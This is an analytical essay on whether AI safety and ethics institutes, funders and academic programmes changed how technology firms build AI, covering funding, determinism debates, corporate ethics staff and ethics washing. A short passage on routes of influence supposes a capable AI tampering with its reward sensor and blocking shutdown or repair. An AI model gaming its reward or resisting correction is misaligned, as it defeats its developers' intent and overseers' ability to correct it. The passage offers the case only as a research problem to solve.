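# Did AI institutes, think tanks and academic programmes change how technology firms build AI?

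## What was built, and how it was supposed to influence technology firms

Private companies do most of the research and development in artificial intelligence, and a handful of them, the frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models. Since about 2000, a much smaller sector has emerged, made up of research institutes, university centres, think tanks, charities and campaign groups. These organisations want AI to be safer or fairer than they expect the companies to make it on their own. Their founders hoped to use writing, research, training and advice to change what firms do. People still argue about whether this worked, and the argument is hard to follow without knowing who these organisations are, who funds them and what they meant to do.

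The institutes, think tanks and academic programmes fall roughly into two streams. AI safety research and advocacy is concerned mainly with severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, up to human extinction. AI ethics is concerned mainly with present harms such as bias, surveillance and concentrated power. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter by Campos and Schiff on the safety stream and its donors, warns that any such division misdescribes many people. Both streams worry about privacy, manipulation and job losses, and both want independent audits. But they have different founders and funders, and they grew out of different events.

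### The AI safety stream

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest of these organisations, the Singularity Institute for AI, in 2000 to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. In 2005, after its staff concluded that AGI might do enormous harm, it turned to the dangers instead. It later took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its subject became alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. People at MIRI thought alignment was an extremely hard technical problem, and that AI progress would probably accelerate sharply at some point, leaving little time to solve it. Critics replied that few of them had a background in technical AI research.

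The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. It brought together philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists to work on large questions about humanity's future. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* credits it with the concept of existential risk, though Bostrom's first paper on the subject came out in 2002, before the institute existed. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought his argument about AI to a general audience. He argued that a machine far more capable than people would be very hard to control once it was running, and that many goals that sound harmless would lead it to do terrible things, so the control problem needs to be solved before anyone builds such a machine.

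Two more books followed, by people with better standing among scientists. In 2017 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, published *Life 3.0*, a survey of possible futures with advanced AI. In 2019 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, published *Human Compatible*. Russell proposed building machines that start out uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from how people behave.

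Tegmark had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which received $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015 and used it to fund research grants. Cambridge got two centres, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the older Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Berkeley got Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in 2016. The Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that the center's launch grant was $5.5 million. Some people from these circles went on to found or join AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

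The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024, when interest in its subject was higher than ever. Its closing statement blamed "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff contracts. By then most of the researchers were not philosophers. In a statement reprinted by The Oxford Times, Bostrom described a growing pressure to conform, followed by a "death by bureaucracy". The institute also admitted in its final report, quoted by the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, that it had put too little into university politics.

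The sources include little of Oxford's side of the closure. The university's statement, available in the online discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, thanks the research team but gives no reason. The account is therefore one-sided, but nothing in it suggests that AI companies played a part or that the research was judged to have failed. Some of the work had already moved elsewhere. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* notes that the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside FHI, had become independent.

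### The AI ethics stream

*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) traces the rise of the ethics stream to a run of scandals in the second half of the 2010s. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that an algorithm used in American criminal courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white ones. In 2018 reporters revealed that the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data on tens of millions of Facebook users for political advertising. The same year, Google employees learned that their company was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage, and many organised against it. Books such as Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* and Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* gave the public a way to think about these problems.

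Several institutions were founded in quick succession. Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition to work out good practice, in 2016. The firms' role as founders is relevant to later criticism of the partnership. The AI Now Institute opened at New York University in 2017, the same year that Princeton started a programme and MIT and Harvard started a joint one. The main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing first met in February 2018. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI) followed in 2019.

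Companies, governments and professional bodies also began to publish short lists of principles for AI. One of Microsoft's is that AI systems "should treat all people fairly", and one of Google's is that AI should be socially beneficial. Green cites an analysis of 36 prominent documents of this kind, which found a rise from 2 in 2014 to 16 in 2018. A wider count in 2019 found 84 sets of guidelines, more than a third of them from the United States and Britain and none from Africa or South America. They mostly agreed on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy.

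By late 2023 the two streams were competing to influence the same governments. In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, Ahmed (2023) made the ethics side's complaint that the idea of safety at Britain's first AI Safety Summit left out harms that had already happened. People had lost state benefits because of AI systems, and refugees had lost asylum claims because of bad machine translation of their testimony. Ahmed worried that a small, rich and tightly connected community would crowd out other ways of thinking about harm. Ahmed also described the safety stream as focused on dangers hundreds of years away, which seems inaccurate, because its largest funder had acted on a much shorter horizon from the start. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2016 essay that announced that funder's move into the field, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance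 that "transformative" AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did) would arrive within 20 years.

### Who paid, and how many people it paid for

That funder was Open Philanthropy, then led by Holden Karnofsky and called Coefficient Giving since 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. By October 2016 it had given about $7.5 million to work on AI risk. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that the total had passed $330 million by October 2023.

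Funding has grown much larger since then. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than it had spent on AI risk in total up to the autumn of 2023, though the categories may not match exactly. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving says it is moving quickly because powerful AI may arrive within a few years and because the field should be ready for a possible wave of new donors.

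Other funders are much smaller, or very new. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, collects the figures below, except for Coefficient's, which are its own. (The digest has $400 million for Coefficient in 2025, added up from public grants.)

| Funder | Source of the money | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
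| Longview Philanthropy | Large donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | Nothing | $250 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |

Many of these figures are best guesses. The Longview forecast, for instance, doubles what the group moved in the first half of the year, and the same money can be counted in two rows. Still, one of the largest expected funders of AI safety in 2026 is a foundation whose wealth depends on the value of a frontier developer, which is new.

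The ethics stream had more funders, and none was dominant enough for its accounts to represent the whole. Green names the MacArthur and Ford Foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Mozilla Foundation, among others. One programme with a published budget, a joint effort by four funders, gave out $3.5 million between 2018 and 2020 to get ethics into undergraduate computer science courses.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that AI safety had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 (300 technical, 100 in policy and other non-technical work) and about 1,100 in 2025 (600 and 500). The analyst looked through team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then guessed. One reader who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this work then, compared with a modelled figure of about 50, and the analyst agreed that 50 was too high. Another noticed that each revision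 had found people missed the time before, and suggested that the current count might be short by half or more. A third compared the field's growth with that of OpenAI, which went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. On those numbers, the entire safety field, including safety researchers inside the companies, was a bit more than a third the size of OpenAI's staff in 2025.

### Four routes into the firms

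A theory of change is an organisation's account of the steps by which it expects its work to produce an outcome. Few of the founders wrote theirs down as fully as Karnofsky, whose essay is a good guide to the safety stream's hopes. Between them, the two streams hoped to influence firms in four ways: persuading the people who build AI, giving them methods they could use, training people who would work for the firms, and advising governments that could impose rules on the firms.

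Persuasion came first because so few people building AI were thinking about its risks. Karnofsky wanted leading AI researchers to take leading roles in working out those risks, and thought their field gave them little reason to. He and his colleagues asked 35 researchers to talk, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 agreed. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, though a few likely ones declined to talk. Most of the 25 had never spent much time on the question. Bostrom's book, FLI's open letters, the ethics stream's lists of principles and the proposals for an engineers' version of the Hippocratic oath also relied on persuasion. This approach can change a product only if the person persuaded has authority inside the firm and keeps using it when that costs money.

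Engineers who were persuaded might still not know what to do, so the second route was to give them methods and tools they could use. Karnofsky's example of a usable research problem concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns the most "reward", a number it receives from its environment. In a video game the reward is the score, so the system learns to play well. A more capable system with access to the real world might instead tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, so that it always shows the maximum, and keep anyone from switching the system off or repairing it. This would solve the problem as posed, but not in a way anyone wants. Testing might not reveal the flaw, because a weaker system could not find this solution. If researchers developed a training method without the flaw, companies could adopt it. The ethics stream also produced work for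 engineers, such as statistical research on fairness and the Ethical OS Toolkit, a set of prompts and checklists for thinking about what a new technology might do.

The third route was to change who works on AI. Karnofsky called this pipeline building and thought it worth doing even if the early research came to nothing, because the people would still be there later. In Ahmed's description of the pipeline from outside, someone reads *Superintelligence*, finds an online forum where people discuss it, and then uses a careers service called 80,000 Hours to get a job, perhaps on alignment at OpenAI. Prize competitions of up to $1 million drew in others. A public list of university courses in technology ethics, which began as one professor's spreadsheet in November 2017, soon had more than 200 entries. These efforts were meant to bring people into the firms. By 2026 Coefficient Giving was also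 trying to draw some people out, because it thought many at frontier developers would achieve more by leaving to start their own projects.

Of the routes to influencing firms, the main funder changed its position most on government. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that regulating AI would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive. He worried that paying people to talk about misuse would give them an incentive to attract attention, which could lead to bad laws, and he was open to funding analysts who would argue against regulation for the foreseeable future. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Matsakis found a cluster of new think tanks in Washington, most of them linked to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that Open Philanthropy's money had helped to build. Some were pressing for limits on advanced models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was funded through a group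 that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before, and the Center for AI Safety, another grantee, had just registered its first federal lobbyist. There were exceptions, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose founder said he was paying for it himself.

### Five levels of influence

The claim that this work "had an influence" can mean at least five things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

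1. Attention: journalists, politicians, executives or the public take up the issue. News coverage, opinion polls and parliamentary hearings are evidence of it.
2. Vocabulary and norms: people who build AI use the field's terms and accept that a responsible firm does certain things. The 84 sets of guidelines are evidence here, and at no other level.
3. Company practice: a firm spends money, hires staff, runs a test, or changes or withholds a product.
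4. Law: a government passes binding rules, or sets up a public body with staff and powers.
5. The pace or direction of the technology: different systems exist, or the same systems arrive sooner or later than they would have.

Influence does not have to follow this order. For example, a legislature can pass a law that no company wanted, and a company can change a product without press coverage.

FLI's open letter of March 2023 drew wide attention and had some effect on the vocabulary of the debate, but it evidently did not slow the technology. It asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories included Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent researchers in the field. Campos and Schiff count the letter among three events of that year that set off major news cycles and months of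 heated debate, and a pause became a standing demand of one wing of the movement. But no frontier developer announced a pause during those six months, and the leading technology companies massively increased their investment in AI. That investment moved talent and power away from universities and nonprofits and towards the companies the letter had asked to pause. Investment might conceivably have grown even faster without the letter, but the news coverage is no evidence of that.

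## The case that firms follow incentives and outside work changes little

The failure of the pause letter would not surprise anyone who thinks that outside work of this kind is futile. Such sceptics can accept that institutes and campaigns won attention, and that companies now use their vocabulary. What they deny is that any of it changed what companies build. Their argument goes roughly like this:

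1. What a technology firm builds, and when, depends on what has become technically possible and on what competition rewards.
2. Research, books, training and advice from outside don't change either of these things by much.
3. So this work changes little about what firms build.

The argument holds even if firms act in good faith, since a company could sincerely admire its critics and still do what its competitors force it to do. It therefore differs from the charge of ethics washing, which is that firms use principles and sponsored research to look responsible and deflect regulation.

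People have different reasons for thinking that outside work changes little. Some think nobody steers technology at all. Others think somebody might, but not outsiders who lack the money and computers. Interviews with ethics staff suggest that even a company's own employees struggle to change its products.

### Does anyone steer technology?

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the most sweeping version of this case. The three founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the entire economy. All had worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and that Besiroglu co-founded in 2022. Fortune reported that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor when he announced Mechanize.

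They argue that every invention depends on earlier ones, which limits the order in which inventions can come. Once the preconditions for an invention exist, somebody soon makes it. If it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else offers, those who refuse it fall behind those who adopt it. AI that can do whole jobs without a human, they say, will offer that kind of advantage in almost every industry. They conclude that people will build it whatever anyone decides now, and that attempts to prevent this can only delay it.

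The main evidence is that different people have often invented the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle seem to have first run their jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for nearly identical telephones on 14 February 1876.

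The observation is old. Kelly (2010) describes how the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas searched scientists' letters and notebooks for parallel inventions between 1420 and 1901, and found at least six men who claimed to have invented the electric railway. Barnett and colleagues add an example from AI. By their estimate, enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed in about 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. They also note that when Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Spaniards and Aztecs had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, street grids, tax officials and standing armies.

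People do seem to have held back some technologies, and Barnett and colleagues offer an explanation for each. Americans could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Countries lose little by waiting on human cloning, which looks like a real exception, because its benefits would take decades to appear. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery failed in the early 19th century, and the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.

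Simultaneous invention shows that individual inventors are replaceable. Without Bell, the world would have had Gray's telephone. But Bell and Gray lived in the same country, under the same patent law, and hoped to sell to the same customers, so their example is weak evidence about what would have happened under different laws or funding. Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out anything that nobody invented.

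Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* gives examples of inventions that came late or went unused. (Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building AI that works for individual users, so both sides of this dispute have a product to sell.) Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently, but Mesoamericans put wheels on toys and never built carts, even though the Maya had paved roads, one over sixty miles long. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals, which would support the determinists, because a precondition would have been missing. Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow themselves. He also cites Roman concrete, which later builders could not reproduce for nearly two thousand years.

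A determinist can answer that Mexico City has plenty of wheels now. Drago objects that a claim compatible with any length of delay is unfalsifiable. He sees the same problem in the talk of decisive advantage, because determinists can say that a technology had the advantage if people built it early and lacked it if they didn't. His objection works better against the general theory than against the claim about AI, because AI's advantage is easy to state in advance. Barnett and colleagues compare a cleaner with better tools, who can still be in only one room at a time, with a robot that cleans alone and that a factory can make a thousand of.

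Renewable energy is Drago's best case. Governments and investors put money into wind and solar power before these could compete with fossil fuels, and now they can. Drago wants AI developers to do the same for systems that help workers instead of replacing them. The example suggests that people can change which technology wins, but the change took subsidies and a great deal of capital, which advocates could never have paid for themselves. The example is therefore more encouraging for a think tank that hopes to influence government spending than for one that hopes to persuade engineers.

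Drago also thinks modern AI is the result of choices. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with money from donors who expected no return, and later released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted it would succeed. Barnett and colleagues could reply that another company would have done the same a year or two later. Nobody can test that, but on either view the choices affected the timing.

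The determinists concede most on timing. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize, which leads Drago to compare them to Marx, who called the revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Barnett and colleagues say openly that people can hasten full automation and deny only that anyone can prevent it. But if hiring engineers can speed up a technology, persuading engineers to work on something else can slow it down. Barnett and colleagues also grant that governments may be able to delay a powerful technology or regulate its use, which much of the AI safety stream would count as success.

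*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply from a self-described technodeterminist, argues that how an outcome comes about matters even if the outcome is inevitable. For example, the United States, Canada, Australia and India were all going to leave British rule eventually, but Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. The writer also considers the harm caused by delay, including the deaths that self-driving cars could have prevented.

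The determinist thesis also leaves room for differences in how AI is built. Barnett and colleagues claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies", in roughly the same order and way. Two AI systems of equal ability would be roughly the same technology even if only one had been seriously tested for dangerous behaviour. For people who fear a catastrophe, that difference could be the important one.

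Another reply is that small causes can change history. In September 1983 Soviet early-warning systems reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If one person at one moment can matter that much, perhaps a small organisation can too. Petrov had no effect on whether nuclear weapons existed, so his case is poor evidence that a few people can redirect a technology, though it is better evidence that they can affect whether it causes a disaster. But if small causes have large effects that nobody can foresee, an institute can't be confident that it is pushing in the right direction.

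Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, probably gives the most useful account of what is at issue. In a 2015 paper on technological determinism, he argued that determinists and their critics can each be right under different conditions. He restated the mechanism in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that technology only creates options, and military and economic competition forces people to take them. When one group gains an advantage by adopting a useful technology, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. If competition forces adoption, people have more choice where competition is weak.

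This suggests which outside proposals will work on AI companies. A firm can adopt a safety method that costs little, or that makes its product more reliable, without falling behind its rivals. It will be much more reluctant to delay a product by six months unless its rivals have to do the same. The pause letter could not bind anyone, so on Dafoe's account its failure was to be expected. A law that applied to every competitor would not have this weakness. Dafoe is not a fatalist, and he wants people who hope to shape history to be realistic about what is possible, so that they put their effort where it will last.

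### What outsiders can afford

Even if technology can be steered, universities and think tanks may not be able to steer it. To change how a firm trains its models, an outsider has to show that another method works on models of that kind, or control something the firm needs. Both require computing power, data, skilled staff or access to the models, and the firms have most of these. So outsiders can do little to change training decisions beyond commenting on them.

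*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, describes how universities lost the means to build leading AI models. (Transformer is a publication about AI, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving.) University researchers worked out many of the basic methods AI systems use to learn. Less than a decade ago, training a language model took only a handful of GPUs, the chips that do the calculations, so a university laboratory could in theory have made the first GPT model, which OpenAI made in 2018. By 2025 a frontier model needed more than 100,000 GPUs, hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing and a team of expensive engineers. The average doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

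Much safety research has also moved from universities to AI companies or to nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. Some company employees, though, report having little more access than academics do. From about 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind also restricted what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described a large group of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. He thought this affected which projects people were willing to start.

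The sums involved are very unequal. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that the four companies planned to invest $725 billion in that year alone. Open Philanthropy had given $330 million by October 2023, about 1/2,200 of that amount.

The comparison slightly understates philanthropy's share because it sets older giving against newer spending. The same funder's forecast for 2026 alone is at least one part in 725 of the capital spending. Adding the forecasts for the other four funders in the earlier table brings the figure to about one part in 440, with some double counting. The two kinds of spending also differ, because capital spending pays for things such as data centres and chips, and a good part of that equipment will serve customers instead of training new models.

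The ratio does show that outsiders can't compete with firms by building their own models. The whole $330 million might have paid for the computing behind one frontier model in 2025. To prove that a safer design works at full scale, a donor would have to raise a similar sum or get a company to try it.

But ideas and rules can influence firms without matching their spending. OpenAI could build on the transformer because Google's researchers had published it. Drafting a rule that governs $725 billion of investment costs a legislature almost nothing by comparison. Testing a model also takes far less computing than training one. The nonprofit METR was formed to run such tests on frontier models, but it needs access, which a developer can refuse unless a law requires it.

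Skilled people are also scarce, and Drago thinks their scarcity limits progress more than a lack of capital does. He cites a researcher who turned down a billion dollars from Meta. If so few people matter, an institute that changes a few minds could influence a firm more than the institute's budget suggests. But Drago says the researcher accepted after Meta reportedly added another half a billion.

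### What happens to ethics staff inside a company

Outsiders may persuade a company to hire people to work on ethics, but those people can change its products only if they have authority, time and some reward for doing so. If the ordinary routines of a technology company leave them without these, the outsiders will have changed little beyond whom the company employs.

The best evidence for this comes from Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They spent about 40 hours in 2022 at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics, contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25. Most of the 25 worked or had worked on "responsible AI" at technology companies, while four worked in machine learning without that focus. The interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes. The names below are pseudonyms.

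Ali and colleagues looked for what sociologists call decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does or achieves. For example, a head teacher can announce a new way of teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether anyone uses it. In the technology companies, Ali and colleagues found three main barriers to putting policy into practice.

The launch schedule was one obstacle for ethics staff. Few interviewees met open hostility, and many engineers said they were happy to help. But product managers controlled the time and money, and executives set launch dates with investors in mind. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after they had trained a model, when any serious change would delay the launch. Advice given early in the design worked better. Kate, who had worked at several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered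 to help teams make a better product.

Metrics also hindered ethics work, because companies judge teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and there is no agreed number for ethics. When ethics staff recommended tools that check how well a model works for different groups of people, engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to look for proof that restricting a harmful feature would cost the company less than leaving it alone, but he never saw evidence that strong.

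Frequent reorganisations were the remaining barrier, because they broke up the personal relationships that the ethics staff relied on. James, for example, had three bosses during a three-month internship.

Ethics staff had so little formal authority that they had to rely on diplomacy, and they carried the risk themselves. Dave, who had started the ethics work at his company, left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower with no protection. Some colleagues barely knew that the ethics staff existed. Siva, a director at a large company, said he had never needed its fairness team because the company was well managed and such problems rarely came up. Academics had publicly criticised that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible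 AI team at their company.

This is good evidence that hiring ethics staff doesn't by itself change products. It is weaker evidence about outside institutes, because Ali and colleagues did not trace the effects of any institute's research or campaigns. The insiders' struggles don't show that outsiders do worse, since outsiders can publish embarrassing findings or lobby for a law without risking a job at the company. Ali and colleagues also describe hiring ethics staff as one way companies responded to public pressure, so people outside the companies had at least influenced hiring.

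Many people refused to take part in the study because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. It's hard to know which way this biased the results, because frustrated staff may have been keener to talk, but those with the worst stories may have had the most to lose. The smallest company in the study had about 6,000 employees, while OpenAI had about 300 in 2021, so the findings may not apply to specialist frontier developers. Interviews also can't show what the products would have been like without the ethics staff. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief on the study, describes all 25 interviewees as AI ethics practitioners, which makes the evidence look slightly broader than it is. Stanford HAI also helped fund the research.

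A small minority of interviewees said their companies required an impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee's approval for any sensitive use, and they mostly liked the system. Many interviewees cited privacy and security as fields where formal checks had become routine. The interviewees also agreed that regulation would make executives take the work seriously, especially if it came with fines. Several thought legal standards would help engineers, who kept asking how fair a model has to be. These views are an argument against relying on persuasion, but hardly against outside work in general, since outsiders can press for such laws. Some interviewees worried about rules that treat every company alike, such as a requirement that all platforms collect demographic data about their users.

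## The case that firms absorbed their critics

Many of the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted regulation because persuasion gave them so little power. Some critics of the industry think companies hired such people, and paid for academic research on ethics, partly to avoid regulation. If so, outsiders influenced the firms mostly by making them look better. These critics accuse the firms of ethics washing. The same charge about AI safety work is called safetywashing.

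The process behind the charge, co-option, has four steps, and each needs its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| A firm funds or hires its critics | Money or jobs go to critics, or likely critics, more readily than to comparable researchers |
| Their work turns into voluntary principles or tests | Funded researchers recommend milder measures than unfunded ones do on the same question |
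| The firm presents this work as proof of responsibility | Executives or lobbyists cite it to legislators, courts or the public |
| Binding rules lose urgency | Legislators drop, delay or weaken a rule because the voluntary work seems to be enough |

The usual comparison is with tobacco. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) recounts how American cigarette companies responded to reports in the early 1950s that linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1954 they ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with public health experts, and they set up a council to fund independent scientists. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent over $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors received a list of the universities and medical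 schools that the council had supported.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that industry money distorts research even when nobody means it to. They don't claim that technology companies set out to corrupt anyone, because no lawsuit has revealed those companies' intentions. The public learned what the tobacco companies had intended only when lawsuits brought out their internal documents.

### How much company money reached AI ethics

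Abdalla and Abdalla checked which computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies. Of the 49 professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015, 33 had published enough about their funding to be classified. Nineteen of the 33, or 58%, had taken company money directly. If none of the other 16 had done so, the share among all 49 would be 39%. When past jobs and graduate funding were also counted, 32 of the 33 had some financial tie to the companies.

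Company funding was widespread, but these numbers don't show that companies targeted their critics. Among AI researchers in general, the share with direct funding was also 58% (48 of 83). Companies seem to have funded AI research of all kinds, including ethics. Anyone with a single ethics paper counted as an ethics researcher. All four universities are among the richest and most prestigious, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

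The survey also can't show whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. The nearest evidence is a set of leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" on some topics. Abdalla and Abdalla suspect that grants to university researchers go through similar checks, but have no documents to prove it.

There is better evidence that companies used ethics research to defend themselves. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Congress that Facebook would set up a group of independent academics to study how people abuse social media in elections. Google advertised how many papers on responsible AI it had released. Companies could also associate themselves with the field cheaply through sponsorship. Parviainen (2024), in *Big Tech’s Capitalization of AI Ethics*, reports that in 2023 a company could sponsor the main conference on fairness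 and accountability in computing for $75,000. In return, the organisers displayed its logo and thanked it in the opening and closing remarks.

### The MIT Media Lab

*The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, by Rodrigo Ochigame (The Intercept, 2019), is the most detailed insider account. Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, in the AI ethics group of its director, Joichi Ito. He left in August 2019, when Ito first apologised for his financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Ito had helped run a $27 million AI ethics fund shared between MIT and Harvard. The fund's first director had led public policy on AI at Google.

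Ochigame distinguishes three kinds of regulation that a technology might face:

1. No legal regulation, so that ethical principles and responsible practices remain voluntary.
2. Moderate regulation, which encourages or requires technical adjustments that don't cost companies much profit.
3. Restrictive regulation, which limits or bans use of the technology.

He argues that companies tend to accept voluntary principles or moderate rules and to oppose bans. Large companies may even prefer moderate rules to none, because they can afford compliance teams and smaller rivals can't. Talk of "ethical AI" helps them because it shifts the debate from whether anyone should use a technology to how to make it fairer. For example, Microsoft lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for laws requiring bias tests of facial recognition, while campaigners elsewhere were asking for bans.

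His main example concerns the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies that the Media Lab had joined. A California bill, S.B. 10, would replace cash bail with a system that relied more on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In November 2018 the partnership's staff asked its academic members to help write a statement to the state's Judicial Council. The draft set out minimum requirements for using the software responsibly. Ochigame and three colleagues objected. They had concluded from their own research that courts shouldn't use such software at all, because its data on arrests and convictions are a poor guide to how people behave.

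After the objections, the staff added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame considers this a meek and easy concession, since none of the partnership's major companies sold such software. He and his colleagues urged Ito to take the lab out of the partnership. Ito had complained to a hedge fund manager that the partnership would "water down stuff we try to say", but the lab stayed. In January 2019 Ito discussed the problem with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and founding co-chair of the partnership. Ochigame says both men described the promotion of AI ethics as "whitewashing" and said they had started with better intentions. Neither responded to Ochigame's requests for comment.

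Ochigame quotes emails written at the time, so his account is good evidence that an industry-led body took a milder line than the academics it had asked for help. It is weaker evidence about the role of money. The Media Lab's ethics fund depended on a foundation and individual investors, including a Microsoft board member, and Ochigame thought the lab could afford to leave the body. He says the lab stayed because Ito was friendly with executives and financiers, some of whom Ito hoped would fund other projects.

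Ochigame's account is weakest on whether any of this delayed binding rules. He doesn't show that California's officials would have acted differently without the partnership's statement. He reports that San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed strict bans on facial recognition in 2019, when the companies' enthusiasm for ethics was near its height. Microsoft's lobbying makes it plausible that more places would otherwise have banned it, but nobody has measured the effect.

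### Critics who left or lost their jobs

If firms absorb their critics, the critics should become quieter over time. Some instead left noisily, or lost their jobs.

The human rights organisation Access Now joined the Partnership on AI hoping to influence companies. In *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it warned that ethical principles could only be a first step and needed binding safeguards. It resigned about a year later, in October 2020. In its resignation letter, it said it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" and that civil society's role in the partnership was shrinking.

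This is one organisation's judgement after a single year, and Access Now gave another reason for leaving in its letter. It wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, but the members disagreed too much for the partnership to support one. A coalition that includes companies selling facial recognition was never likely to call for a ban, so the letter supports Ochigame's view that such bodies favour mild measures. But Access Now had not been won over, and it left to campaign for bans because more governments were willing to consider them.

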